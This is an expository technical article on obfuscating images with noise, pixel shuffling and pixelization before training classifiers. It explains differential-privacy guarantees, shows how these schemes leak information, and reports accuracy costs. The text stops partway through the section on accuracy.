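# Hiding images with noise and pixel shuffling, and what it costs in classifier accuracy

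## Hiding images from people while keeping them usable for training

Image obfuscation changes a picture so that its content is hard to recognise, without fully encrypting it. Publishers of street photographs use it on faces and number plates. Machine-learning researchers have tried using it to train neural networks on pictures whose content should stay hidden from people.

Suppose a hospital has thousands of chest X-rays with diagnoses and wants software that can spot pneumonia, but has neither the hardware nor the staff to build it. It uploads the X-rays and diagnoses to a cloud company, whose servers train a classifier (a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of categories) and send it back. The servers have to hold the images to do this, so anyone with access to the servers can open them. *Bit-ViP* (Tanwar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for someone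 who wants a network to recognise activities in footage from their home and office cameras. That footage also shows the family's faces and daily routine. *Learnable Image Encryption* (Tanaka, 2018) raised the problem for surveillance research, where people do not want to appear in a dataset because the developers could watch what they did.

Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on data that stay encrypted throughout, would solve the problem if it were not so slow. In *You Can Use But Cannot Recognize*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet, a common type of image network, at about 600 plain images a second. Under homomorphic encryption the rate fell to 0.0005 a second, or one image every 33 minutes. With their own method, which rearranges pixels, it was 595 a second. Obfuscation adds so little time because it requires only some arithmetic before the upload, which Raynal,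 Achanta and Humbert (2020) estimate at a few milliseconds per picture in *Image Obfuscation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*. However, it provides weaker secrecy than homomorphic encryption and usually makes the classifier less accurate.

### The curious server

Most work on the problem assumes an "honest but curious" server, whose operator trains the model as agreed but also tries to learn what the pictures show. The operator sees every obfuscated image and can show it to other people or run recognition software on it, though Raynal and colleagues assume that the operator has no copy of any original. The data owner obfuscates the images before uploading them because, as Zhang, He and Lee (2018) explain in *Privacy-preserving Machine Learning through Data Obfuscation*, a malicious provider could switch off any protection that runs on its own machines.

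The labels are not hidden. Li and colleagues leave them visible because training needs them. Raynal and colleagues argue that labels matter less, since in a collection of MRI scans, whether a scan contains a tumour is less sensitive than the patient's age, sex or other illnesses. Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, add that the diagnoses belonging to chest X-rays may already be accessible through public health registries. These premises are reasonable only for some collections. A diagnosis is harmless only as long as nothing links it to a name, and the file may still contain such a link when the pixels do not. Tanwar and colleagues list timestamps, device numbers and GPS positions as information their method does not protect. They also count only exact or near-exact recovery as a breach, and do not consider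 attackers who use a generative model to invent a plausible picture that fits the obfuscated one.

### What the methods do to the pixels

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour image has three such grids. Here is a 4 by 4 grid with a dark left half and a bright right half, followed by a noisy version and a shuffled version.

```
original             noise, σ = 20        shuffled, window size 2

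 10  20 200 210       23   0 205 241       30  10 210 230
 30  40 220 230       22  57 201 232       40  20 200 220
 50  60 180 190       76  49 145 199       80  50 160 180
 70  80 160 170       67 102 174 154       60  70 190 170
```

Noise addition adds a separate random number to each pixel's value, usually drawn from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centred on zero. The noise strength σ is the standard deviation of that distribution, so at σ = 20 about two thirds of the pixels change by less than 20. The random number for the second pixel in the top row was −24, which lowered its value from 20 to −4. An ordinary image file cannot store negative values, so the pixel was set to 0.

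Window shuffling divides the image into squares, called windows, and rearranges the pixels inside each one. The window size is the side length of each square in pixels. The shuffled grid still contains all sixteen original numbers, each in its original window, so the dark and bright halves remain visible but any pattern finer than two pixels is lost. With a window size of 4, the whole grid would be a single window, and shuffling would mix the two halves as well.

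Papers also use three other operations. Pixelization replaces each square block with its average, which would reduce the grid above to the four values 25, 215, 65 and 175. A variant called DP-Pix then adds random noise to each value. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and the pixels around it, giving nearer pixels more weight. (Papers on blurring also use σ, but for the width of the blur in pixels.) Mixing takes a weighted average of two or more whole images, pixel by pixel, so pixel values of 10 and 90 with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give 30. Raynal and colleagues add noise or shuffle first, then mix, and give the result the label of the image with the largest weight.

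### Training, accuracy and chance

A neural network classifier is a function $f_\theta$ with a great many adjustable numbers, the parameters $\theta$. It takes an image $x$ and returns a label. Training compares its answers with the true labels $y$, measures the error with a loss function $L$, and looks for the parameters that make the total as small as possible:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i L(y_i, f_\theta(x_i)).$$

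Zhang and colleagues also penalize needless complexity. At each small step of the search, the program takes a batch of images, computes the gradient (how the loss would change if each parameter moved a little), and shifts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. An epoch is one pass through the whole collection. Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on labelled images not used in training.

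An accuracy figure means little without the accuracy of the same network on plain images and the accuracy of blind guessing, which is $1/N$ for $N$ equally common classes. *Beyond Classification* (Ranke, Hübner and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures of 15 kinds of animal, where chance is 6.67% and a network trained on plain images scored 87.00%. Raynal and colleagues used only cats and dogs, where chance is 50% and their plain-image accuracy is 93.35%. An obfuscated collection that yields 60% has kept much of its value for the 15-animal task but would have lost most of it for the cat-and-dog task.

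Ranke and colleagues point out that a classification network needs only enough statistical difference between the classes to separate them, and can do without much of the layout of the scene. Tasks such as detecting objects or estimating a person's pose depend on layout, so a good classification score does not guarantee good results on them.

### Differential privacy, and two places to put the noise

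Noise has one attraction that plain shuffling lacks. If its amount is right, it comes with a mathematical guarantee, differential privacy (DP). A random procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring inputs $D$ and $D'$ and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Someone who sees the output can then learn only a limited amount about which of the two inputs produced it. With $\delta = 0$, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.72 at ε = 1, and about 2,981 at ε = 8, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. Rao and colleagues give 0.1 to 10 as the typical range. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) notes that the original definition had no δ. This term allows for a small chance that the guarantee fails, and researchers normally set it far below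 one divided by the number of records.

The same value of ε guarantees different things for a dataset and for a single picture, because the neighbouring inputs are different. In model training, neighbouring inputs are two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra image-label pair, so the guarantee concerns whether a given picture was in the dataset. When noise is added to a picture, the input is that picture, and its neighbours are other pictures that differ from it in some limited way. The choice of neighbours also determines the sensitivity, and therefore how much noise is needed.

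The best-known method of private training is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step it computes a separate gradient for every example, clips any that exceed a fixed length, averages them and adds Gaussian noise. Clipping limits how much any single image can change the parameters, and the noise masks the small effect that remains. DP-SGD doesn't alter the images themselves. *Privacy Blur* (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setting, in which a trusted party holds the raw data and only the finished model becomes public. DP-SGD therefore can't protect a hospital's X-rays from a server the hospital distrusts, because the server would need the raw images to run it. It would help a hospital that trains the model on its own machines and worries about what strangers could extract from the result.

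The method now works well in that setting. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, reached 88.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, at ε = 8. That is 1.4 points below the same network without privacy, although the network had first learned from a separate collection of four billion images. They also explain how much protection this seemingly large ε gives. An attacker trying to identify which one of a group of equally likely candidates was in the training data cannot expect to succeed more than half the time unless outside knowledge has already cut the group to fewer than 18. Rao and colleagues keep the labels public and add noise to the network's output probabilities during training. They report accuracies of 88.17% at ε = 4 and 82.96% at ε = 1 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

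None of these figures can be fairly compared with results for noisy images. Rao and colleagues call a direct comparison with methods that release a private picture "ill-defined". A gradient averages over many examples, so moderate noise can hide the contribution of one, but a picture released by itself is not averaged with others. Mahloujifar and colleagues describe differentially private release of data in general as very challenging, and cite impossibility results. Differential privacy survives any further processing of the output. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to explain why a privately trained model is safe to publish. A model that has learned only from differentially private pictures therefore has the same guarantee as the pictures, but training a model privately does not make its training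 pictures private.

Papers do not always distinguish adding noise to images from differential privacy. Li and colleagues compare their shuffling with a method they label "DP", but they give its strength as a σ of 50 rather than as an ε. The comparison shows how well the network performed with that much noise, but not how much privacy the noise provided.

### Three experiments that look alike

Researchers who report "accuracy under obfuscation" may have run any of three different experiments.

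Raynal and colleagues train on obfuscated pictures but test on clean ones, because they expect the client to use the finished model on clean pictures. Before each epoch the client obfuscates all its training pictures again with new noise, new shuffles and new choices of pictures to mix, so over 20 epochs the server receives 20 different versions of the training set. Accuracy drops if what the network learns from obfuscated pictures doesn't carry over to clean ones.

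Li and colleagues, Tanaka, and Ranke and colleagues obfuscate the test pictures as well as the training pictures. This suits an owner who wants to send the server later queries without revealing the pictures. Testing the network on the same kind of picture it was trained on should help accuracy, but the test pictures have also lost detail, which should hurt it. It isn't obvious which effect is larger for a given obfuscation. A model that scores well on obfuscated pictures might also do badly on clean photographs, since it was never trained on them.

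Mahloujifar and colleagues obfuscate only a region, such as a face or a number plate, in collections meant for public release. A detector finds the region and produces a mask $M$, equal to 1 inside it and 0 elsewhere. The published image is

$$X \odot (1 - M) + O(X) \odot M,$$

where $O$ is the chosen obfuscation and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Everything outside the mask stays sharp. A network that is learning to recognise dogs has little use for the faces of their owners, so a small loss of accuracy in this design is weak evidence about what the same operation would do to a whole image.

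### Fresh and keyed shuffles

In the shuffled grid above, each of the four windows has its own random permutation. In a fresh shuffle, the program draws a new permutation for every window of every image and then discards it. Raynal and colleagues use this method. In a keyed shuffle, the program draws one permutation, keeps it secret and reuses it for every window of every image. If the top-left window's permutation had been the key, the top-right window would have come out as 220, 200 above 230, 210, with its lower-left pixel moved to the upper left, as in the top-left window. Anyone who has the key can reverse a keyed shuffle perfectly, but after a fresh shuffle even the owner has no rule for putting the pixels back. Ranke and colleagues use "obfuscation" only for irreversible changes and call the keyed kind "encryption", though they note that the word implies nothing about security. Others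 use the terms more loosely, and Li and colleagues apply both to one method.

It can be hard to find out which kind a paper used. Tanaka cuts colour images into 4 by 4 blocks, splits every 8-bit value into an upper and a lower half, reverses the intensity at randomly selected positions and shuffles the 96 resulting numbers. The description calls the shuffle random and doesn't mention reusing it. A later paper, *Visual Security Evaluation of Learnable Image Encryption Methods against Ciphertext-only Attacks* (2020), states that all blocks use the same secret keys. *Attacks on Image Encryption Schemes for Privacy-Preserving Deep Neural Networks* (2020) says its authors believe that the images behind Tanaka's accuracy figures also shared a single key.

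Reusing a permutation affects accuracy because it always moves a pixel from a given position in the window to the same new place, a pattern that a network can learn to work with. Ranke and colleagues showed this with a jigsaw task, in which a network puts the shuffled pieces of a picture back in order. Networks trained on pictures with one fixed key solved the puzzles well. When the test pictures had a different key, the score fell towards chance, which is 6.25% for a 4 by 4 puzzle. With the fresh version of the shuffle there was no key to learn, and the score was already close to chance once the windows were as large as the puzzle pieces.

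## What can be proved about noised and shuffled images

A proof that a single picture is private must specify which other pictures an observer should be unable to tell it from. If that set includes every possible picture, the released version must look almost the same whatever the original was, so a classifier can learn nothing from it. Researchers who want both a proof and a usable picture therefore settle for a smaller set, and its size strongly affects how private and how usable the picture is.

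### Images that differ in a few pixels

In *Image Pixelization with Differential Privacy*, Fan (2018) proposed a definition that several later papers build on. Two images are m-neighbours if they have the same dimensions and differ in at most m pixels. Those pixels can be anywhere and differ by any amount. A method that is ε-differentially private for m-neighbours therefore hides anything that occupies at most m pixels, and ε determines how strongly. A pedestrian, a van or a sign takes up about 360 pixels in one of Fan's surveillance frames, and the area around the eyes takes up about 120 in a small portrait.

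Fan obtains the guarantee from the Laplace mechanism, a standard tool of differential privacy. It adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Its scale $s$ is the average size of the noise, ignoring the sign, and its standard deviation is $s\sqrt{2}$. The probability density of a noise value $z$ is

$$\frac{1}{2s}\, e^{-|z|/s}.$$

Suppose a released value is $r$, and the true value was $u$ in one image and $v$ in the other. The two likelihoods of seeing $r$ differ by a factor of at most $e^{|u-v|/s}$. The noise is drawn independently for each value, so the factors multiply, and the total exponent is at most the sum of the absolute differences divided by $s$. The sensitivity is the largest possible sum of absolute differences between two neighbouring images. Setting $s$ to the sensitivity divided by ε therefore keeps the total factor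 at or below $e^{\varepsilon}$.

For a grey image, m pixels can each change by up to 255, so the sensitivity is $255m$. With Fan's default settings of m = 16 and ε = 0.5, the noise scale is 255 × 16 / 0.5 = 8,160. After clipping to the pixel range of 0 to 255, about 98% of the pixels would be pure black or pure white, almost regardless of the original picture.

DP-Pix makes the noise affordable by pixelizing first. When a pixel changes by 255, the average of its b by b block changes by only $255/b^2$. The sensitivity therefore falls to

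$$\frac{255m}{b^2},$$

whether the m changed pixels share one block or lie in several. With blocks of 16 by 16 pixels it is 15.9, and the noise scale at ε = 0.5 is about 32, which corresponds to a σ of 45. Clipping the result to the range from 0 to 255, like any further processing, leaves the guarantee intact. In ordinary pixelization larger blocks always make the picture worse. In Fan's tests on street scenes and faces they made the noised picture better, because the noise shrank faster than the detail.

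### How much of a picture 16 pixels cover

The guarantee weakens for pictures that differ in more than 16 pixels (a 4 by 4 patch), because ε grows by 0.5 with each step of 16 pixels needed to turn one into the other. Two 128 by 128 images that differ in all 16,384 pixels are 1,024 steps apart, so ε is 1,024 × 0.5 = 512. Comparing an all-black image with an all-white one gives the same number, since their 64 blocks differ by 255 each, and 64 × 255 divided by the noise scale of 31.875 is 512. At that ε, one picture may be $10^{222}$ times as likely as the other to have produced a given output, so the guarantee offers no practical protection.

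The table gives the worst case for smaller secrets, with 16 by 16 blocks throughout. The face example comes from *Obfuscation of Images via Differential Privacy* (Croft, Sack and Shi, 2021), which points out that hiding a face of roughly 100 by 100 pixels requires m = 10,000.

| What differs between the two pictures | Pixels | ε at Fan's default noise | Noise scale needed for ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
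| A 4 by 4 patch | 16 | 0.5 | 32 |
| The area around the eyes | 120 | 3.75 | 239 |
| A pedestrian | 360 | 11.25 | 717 |
| A 100 by 100 face | 10,000 | 312.5 | 19,922 |
| A whole 128 by 128 image | 16,384 | 512 | 32,640 |

These figures are for grey images. A colour pixel has three values that can all change, so Croft and colleagues multiply the sensitivity by three. Real pairs of images usually differ less than an all-black and an all-white image. If the 64 blocks of two images differ by 30 on average, the exponent is about 60 instead of 512, which still allows the probabilities to differ by a factor of about $10^{26}$.

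The choice of m therefore matters at least as much as ε, although ε is the number people quote. In *Privacy Enhancement for Cloud-Based Few-Shot Learning*, Parnami, Usama and colleagues (2022) ran DP-Pix at ε = 3 and m = 1, which protects one pixel. By the formula, their noise scale was 21 for 2 by 2 blocks and 0.85, less than one grey level, for 10 by 10 blocks. If two grey images of the size they used for faces, 84 by 84 pixels, differed in every pixel, the ε for that pair would be 21,168.

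Croft and colleagues tried to use the randomness more efficiently. Their method divides a pixelized picture into tiles of 3 by 3 blocks and allows four brightness levels per block, which makes 262,144 possible tiles. It then replaces each original tile with one drawn at random, favouring candidates with a high SSIM, a standard score of structural similarity between two images. The guarantee covers all pairs of pictures, so one ε has to be divided among the tiles. A grey 96 by 96 image with 16 by 16 blocks has only four tiles, but at ε = 0.5 the most similar candidate for a tile is still at most 6% more likely to be drawn than the least similar one. The result would be close to a random pattern. Choosing the noise more cleverly does not solve the problem, because a small ε for the whole picture means by definition that the output hardly depends on the picture.

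### What Gaussian noise of σ = 50 guarantees

Li and colleagues did not give an ε for their noise of σ = 50, but one can calculate it. Gaussian noise cannot satisfy differential privacy with δ = 0, because the ratio of the two likelihoods grows without limit in the tails, so any guarantee also needs a small δ.

A convenient route to the number is zero-concentrated differential privacy, a variant of the definition that measures privacy loss by a single quantity ρ. For Gaussian noise,

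$$\rho = \frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad \varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the straight-line distance between two neighbouring images, that is, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. Take the smallest neighbourhood there is, one grey pixel that may change by 255. At σ = 50, ρ is 255² / 5,000 = 13.0, and at δ = 10⁻⁵ this gives an ε of about 37. The conversion is slightly pessimistic, but an exact calculation still gives 34. Someone who knew every other pixel of the picture could easily tell whether this one had been black or white. That is no surprise, since 255 is five times the standard deviation of the noise. To bring ε down to 1 for this single pixel, σ would have to be about 1,250.

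For whole images, ε is much larger because ρ is proportional to the number of pixels that change. Two 128 by 128 greyscale images, one all black and the other all white, have an ε above 200,000. The noise gives ε ≈ 1 for two images that differ by 10 grey levels in a single pixel. Nobody needs that difference hidden, so adding noise with a σ of 50 should not count as differential privacy unless it is stated which images count as neighbours.

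### Why noise averages out

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, while the noise on them is independent, so averaging them reduces the noise without changing the underlying brightness much. If an 8 by 8 patch shows a nearly uniform part of a wall, the noise in the average of its 64 pixels has a standard deviation of σ divided by the square root of 64, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel. A σ of 50 therefore falls to 6.25. The average loses the wall's texture but gives a close estimate of its brightness.

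Clipping can shift this average. If the wall is black, negative values become 0, so at σ = 50 the patch averages about 20 instead of 0. An attacker who knows σ can calculate the shift for every true brightness and undo it.

Such averaging doesn't break differential privacy, because the formula for ρ already accounts for it. But noise strong enough to mask one pixel doesn't necessarily mask the shapes that many pixels form together. At σ = 50, two images that differ by 20 grey levels in a single pixel have an ε of 2, while two that differ by that much in all 64 pixels of a patch have an ε of about 20.

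DP-Pix resists averaging better, even though its noise looks no stronger. If someone takes an image with noise of σ = 50 on every pixel and averages it over 16 by 16 blocks, the noise left on each block average is about 3. With Fan's default settings, DP-Pix leaves noise of σ = 45 on the same averages, because it averages first and then adds one random number per block. Its noise on the coarse picture is therefore about 14 times as strong, and it discards the fine detail altogether. *Differential Privacy for Image Publication* (Fan, 2019) uses the same order of operations in a method called DP-Blur. Noising every pixel and then blurring would require noise scaled to the full sensitivity of $255m$, so DP-Blur first runs DP-Pix with small blocks, then enlarges the result to the original size and blurs it. The blur smooths the visible noise without affecting the privacy guarantee, which the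 DP-Pix step already provides.

An attacker can also reduce the noise by averaging several noised copies of an image. If 20 copies each have fresh noise of σ = 20, their average has noise of σ = 20/√20, or about 4.5. This matters for the scheme of Raynal and colleagues, in which the client adds new noise to its pictures before each of 20 epochs. If the client only adds noise, without mixing pictures, a server that can match up the versions of each picture can average them into a much cleaner one than any it received.

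The corresponding rule in differential privacy is composition. Two releases with privacy parameters ε₁ and ε₂ together satisfy ε₁ + ε₂, and Croft and colleagues stress that this holds even if two websites publish the same photograph without coordinating. Twenty fresh DP-Pix versions at ε = 0.5 therefore have a combined ε of 10. For Gaussian noise the values of ρ add up, and here the rule matches the averaging attack exactly:

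$$20 \times \frac{\Delta^2}{2 \cdot 20^2} = \frac{\Delta^2}{2 \cdot (20/\sqrt{20})^2}.$$

Twenty copies at σ = 20 reveal exactly as much as one copy at σ = 4.47. For one grey pixel that can change by 255, ε rises from about 142 with one copy at σ = 20 to about 1,900 with twenty.

*DP-Image* (2021) describes a case where the ε values are not added together: if a change can affect only one part of the data, and each part gets its own noise at ε, the whole still satisfies ε. So when only one pixel may differ, an image with many blocks has no larger ε than an image with few. The values do add up when the same pixels are released repeatedly with fresh noise. For video, where a face appears in many frames, Fan suggests noising the face once and pasting the same noisy version into the later frames. The equivalent for a training set is to noise each picture once and reuse the result in every epoch,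 so that uploads after the first give the server no new information.

### Counting the orders of a shuffled window

Shuffling adds no random values to the pixels, so none of these calculations apply to it. Its defenders count permutations instead. A window of 6 by 6 pixels can be arranged in 36! ways (36 × 35 × 34 and so on down to 1), which is about 3.7 × 10⁴¹, or 2¹³⁸. Li and colleagues note that windows of this size or larger have more than 2¹²⁸ possible orders, and conclude that restoring an image by brute force is practically impossible. They are right about trying every order, but it is misleading to compare shuffling to modern encryption, which commonly has 2¹²⁸ possible keys.

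The number of possible orderings shows how long it would take to try them all, but an attacker doesn't have to do that. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has 26! keys, about 2⁸⁸, yet people solve such ciphers by hand, because the letter that stands for E is still the most frequent. Photographs also have regularities, such as smooth surfaces and continuous edges. A nearly correct ordering of a shuffled window produces a nearly correct picture, whereas a nearly correct key to good encryption produces nonsense. An attacker can therefore improve the ordering step by step and stop as soon as the content is recognisable.

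Many of the orders also produce the same picture. All 36! orders of a window of uniform sky look identical. A window with half black and half white pixels has about nine billion (2³³) distinct arrangements. Under a keyed shuffle, each window is further evidence about the key, so the windows do not protect each other.

The number of possible orders can also understate the protection. After a fresh shuffle, an attacker who tried every order would find many plausible pictures and could not tell which was the original. A faster computer would not help, because the information about the order is gone, but the attacker may not need the order.

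### The thumbnail that survives shuffling

Take a window with pixel values $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and any permutation $\pi$ of its positions. Addition doesn't depend on order, so

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_{\pi(i)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i.$$

Shuffling the pixels within a window does not change their average. In the 4 by 4 grid shown earlier, the shuffled version has the same four window averages as the original. An observer who replaces every window with its average therefore gets exactly the image that pixelization with the same block size would have produced. This requires no key or training data, and the only guesswork is in finding the window size.

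With a window size of 8, this yields a 28 by 28 full-colour thumbnail of a 224 by 224 image, a common input size for classifiers. Larger windows make the thumbnail coarser, with 14 by 14 pixels at a window size of 16. It shrinks to a single average colour only when the window covers the whole image.

Li and colleagues shuffle each colour channel separately in addition to moving whole pixels, but this still preserves each window's average colour, because every channel keeps the same set of values within the window. If a method also exchanged values between channels within a window, the thumbnail would lose its colours but keep its overall brightness. Li and colleagues also vary the window size across the image, guided by a score of pixel disorder called Visual Feature Entropy. An observer who does not know where the small windows are can average over the largest size in use, provided the small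 windows fit inside the large ones. The argument does not apply to Tanaka's scheme, because its intensity reversals and its mixing of half-values do not preserve the average.

A shuffled image reveals more than a pixelized one. The observer sees every value in the window, and so knows its darkest and brightest pixels, its contrast, and whether it contains a few strong colours or many weak ones. Anyone can turn the shuffled image into the pixelized image, but not the reverse. Any attack on pixelized images therefore works at least as well on shuffled images when the window is the same size as the pixelization block, regardless of the number of permutations.

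If two images have the same values in every window and differ only in the order of those values, a fresh shuffle produces exactly the same distribution of outputs for both. In terms of differential privacy, this means ε = 0 for that pair, which no amount of noise can achieve. It stays at 0 over repeated releases, because a second fresh shuffle reveals the same values as the first. A client that reshuffles its images before every epoch therefore loses no further privacy, whereas a client that adds fresh noise each time loses a great deal. For all other pairs of images, shuffling gives no protection.

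Now let two images differ in the values of some window. One pixel that is brighter by a single grey level is enough. Let $S$ be the set of all images that shuffling can produce from the first image $A$. Then shuffling $A$ gives a member of $S$ with probability 1, and shuffling the second image $B$ does so with probability 0. The definition of differential privacy would require

$$1 \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot 0 + \delta,$$

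which no finite ε satisfies unless δ is 1, and a guarantee that may fail with probability 1 is no guarantee. The argument applies to keyed shuffles too, and to pixelization without noise, where two images with different block averages always have different outputs. In DP-Pix the noise is what makes the proof possible, and the averaging only reduces how much of it is necessary.

Adding noise to a shuffled picture restores a finite ε, at least as good as the noise alone would give. But averaging the pixels in each window still cancels much of the noise. With σ = 50 and a window size of 8, this averaging recovers the thumbnail with an error of about 6 grey levels per window.

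### Guarantees that depend on distance

Since nobody can release a useful picture that is indistinguishable from all others, some researchers ask only that similar pictures be hard to tell apart. Metric differential privacy puts this into the definition. For any two inputs $X_1$ and $X_2$, any output $R$ and a chosen distance $d$, it requires

$$\Pr[K(X_1) = R] \le e^{\varepsilon\, d(X_1, X_2)} \, \Pr[K(X_2) = R].$$

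The same idea is used with location data. Adding noise to the position a phone reports can hide which street its owner is on but still reveal the city, which is enough for a weather forecast.

Croft and colleagues define $d$ as the average difference between the elements of two images, scaled so that identical images have distance 0 and opposite extremes have distance 1, so the parameter ε describes the most dissimilar pair. They recommend reading the guarantee at small distances but decline to say which distance is right. For example, at a distance of 0.01, the factor is $e^{0.01\varepsilon}$.

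DP-Pix satisfies a guarantee of this kind unchanged, because the exponent in its proof is the sum of the actual block differences. On a 128 by 128 image with Fan's default settings, ε on this scale is 512. For two images whose block averages differ by 2.55 grey levels on average (a distance of 0.01), the factor is $e^{5.12}$, or about 167. At a tenth of that difference, it is 1.7. The guarantee is therefore strong for nearly identical pictures, but it becomes too weak to be useful well before the pictures differ as much as those of two different people.

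The main difficulty is choosing a distance that corresponds to what the owner wants to hide. A small tumour changes few pixels, so a scan with it is close to the same scan without it, and the definition protects the difference well. Moving a person's head slightly to the left reveals nothing sensitive but changes thousands of pixels. Partly for this reason, Croft and colleagues' main method adds the noise inside a network that generates faces, at a layer whose numbers describe facial features, instead of adding it to pixels. The output is a realistic picture of somebody else. This works for faces the network can represent, but it doesn't help a hospital whose classifier has to work on the real scan.

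The guarantee also covers only the data that noise is added to. An earlier method added noise to an image's singular values, which measure how strongly each of a set of underlying patterns contributes to the image. Croft and colleagues object that this method released the patterns unchanged, and that nobody had investigated what the patterns revealed.

### Guarantees that depend on the people in the pictures

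Mahloujifar and colleagues consider ordinary differential privacy too strict for obfuscating faces, since it would make any two faces indistinguishable. They adapt a framework called profile-based privacy, which asks only that each person be confusable with enough others. A person's profile $P_k$ is the distribution of all pictures of that person's face, across angles and lighting. An obfuscation is private if, after it, every profile is hard to distinguish from at least N others. To measure "hard to distinguish" they use the Rényi divergence of order α,

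$$D_\alpha(P, Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \ln \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\!\left[\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{\alpha}\right],$$

which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. Larger values of α give more weight to rare pictures that would give a person away.

The results for the common operations depend on how much each one discards. Cropping, which here means painting the region black, turns every face into the same picture, so the divergence between any two profiles becomes 0. A Gaussian blur at full numerical precision discards nothing. It maps different images to different images, which only relabels the outcomes, so the divergence doesn't change. Blurring software rounds its results, so this theorem doesn't strictly apply to it, but the rounding gives little protection in attacks on real blurred images.

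Pixelization never increases the divergence, and may reduce it. Mahloujifar and colleagues give the two extremes. If one profile is always an all-black image and the other always an all-white one, pixelization achieves nothing. If the profiles are overlapping Gaussian clouds, they argue, it increases the overlap. A short calculation shows when that happens. Suppose that both clouds have the same spread $\tau$ in every pixel, and that the average faces differ by $d_i$ at pixel $i$ of a block. The block's contribution to the divergence goes from

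$$\frac{\alpha}{2\tau^2} \sum_i d_i^2 \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{\alpha}{2\tau^2} \cdot \frac{1}{b^2}\Big(\sum_i d_i\Big)^2.$$

The block's contribution falls to 0 if the differences within it cancel out, as they would for a different pattern of wrinkles, and stays the same if one face is uniformly darker than the other across the block. So pixelization hides differences finer than a block and leaves broad ones such as skin tone, hair and the outline of the head. A window shuffle also keeps the broad differences, by the thumbnail argument.

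For DP-Pix with Gaussian noise of strength σ, Mahloujifar and colleagues state a numerical bound:

$$D_\alpha \le \frac{\alpha\, W_2(P_k, P_l)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

Here $W_2$ is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the root-mean-square distance that one person's pictures have to move to become the other's. Under the bound, people who look alike get more protection, and more noise helps everyone. As stated, though, the bound does not hold for every α above 1. Suppose one person's 32 by 32 pictures are always black, and the other's are black too except for one in 10,000, which is white. If each picture is reduced to a single block and noise of σ = 10 is added, the bound at α = 2 is 133, but the true divergence is about 632. The rare white picture identifies its owner almost with certainty but has little effect on an average over all pictures. The bound does hold in the limit as α approaches 1, and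 it holds for larger α if the average distance is replaced by the greatest distance that any picture has to move.

Even a correct bound would not establish how private a given release is. Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that N and ε depend on the people and photographs in the collection, and that no general guarantee for an obfuscation method is therefore possible. To calculate these values, an owner would have to know the distribution of each person's pictures. The framework explains why some operations protect better than others, but it does not provide a privacy guarantee for a particular dataset.

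### Are pixels the right thing to protect?

Fan's guarantee covers every region of up to m pixels, so the owner doesn't have to rely on a detector that might miss a sensitive one. The owner can set m to suit the size of what they want to hide. Unlike a test against known attacks, the proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, by people with any amount of outside knowledge. For something small, such as a house number in a wide street scene, moderate noise can be enough for a meaningful guarantee.

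The DP-Pix guarantee is much less meaningful for identity. If a portrait had ε = 1 with respect to every other portrait, an attacker choosing among 40 equally likely people could be right at most $e/(e + 39)$, or 6.5%, of the time. Fan tested DP-Pix at ε = 1 and m = 16 on small portraits of 40 people, and a network trained on labelled examples named the right person 77.5% of the time. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because ε = 1 applies only to portraits that differ in at most 16 pixels. Each portrait has 10,304 pixels, so the ε between two entirely different ones can reach 644. A reader who saw only "ε = 1" would expect much stronger protection of identity.

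Fan later raised a more basic objection in *Privacy Challenges and Solutions for Image Data Sharing*. Differential privacy assumes that removing a record would be enough to protect it, which is often reasonable for a patient in a database but can fail for pixels. Fan shows that simple interpolation rebuilds an image with high accuracy from a sample of pixels so sparse that they are barely visible. Removing a pixel hides very little if its neighbours have nearly the same value, so a guarantee for one pixel at a time is weak. Fan therefore warns that methods with such guarantees may protect less than their designers intended. A larger m helps, provided that it covers everything that reveals the secret, including the parts from which someone could infer the rest.

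Likewise, a guarantee for each photograph is not a guarantee for a person who appears in many of them. If 20 noised portraits each satisfy ε = 0.5 for some set of neighbours, a person who appears in all of them has only the weaker, combined guarantee of ε = 10. To calculate this total, the owner of the collection has to know which pictures show the same person, and nobody knows that for a set of street photographs.

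## Classifier accuracy when noise is added

Researchers have to train a classifier to find out how well it learns from noised images, because a privacy proof does not establish this. Their results differ far more than the strength of the noise would suggest. In two papers with three authors in common, researchers added noise of σ = 50 to MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. MobileNet, a network designed for phones, lost 46 percentage points of accuracy in one paper and 0.2 in the other.

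### Noise on a third of the pixels

Zhang and colleagues converted CIFAR-10 to greyscale and added Gaussian noise (σ = 75) to a random third of the pixels in each picture they wanted to protect. A 34-layer ResNet lost about 2 points of accuracy when they treated half of the 50,000 training pictures this way, and about 5 when they treated all of them. The noise did not slow the training, since every version reached its best accuracy after roughly the same number of epochs. A different network, trained on only 10,000 or 2,500 pictures, lost no more than 5 points when they treated every picture.

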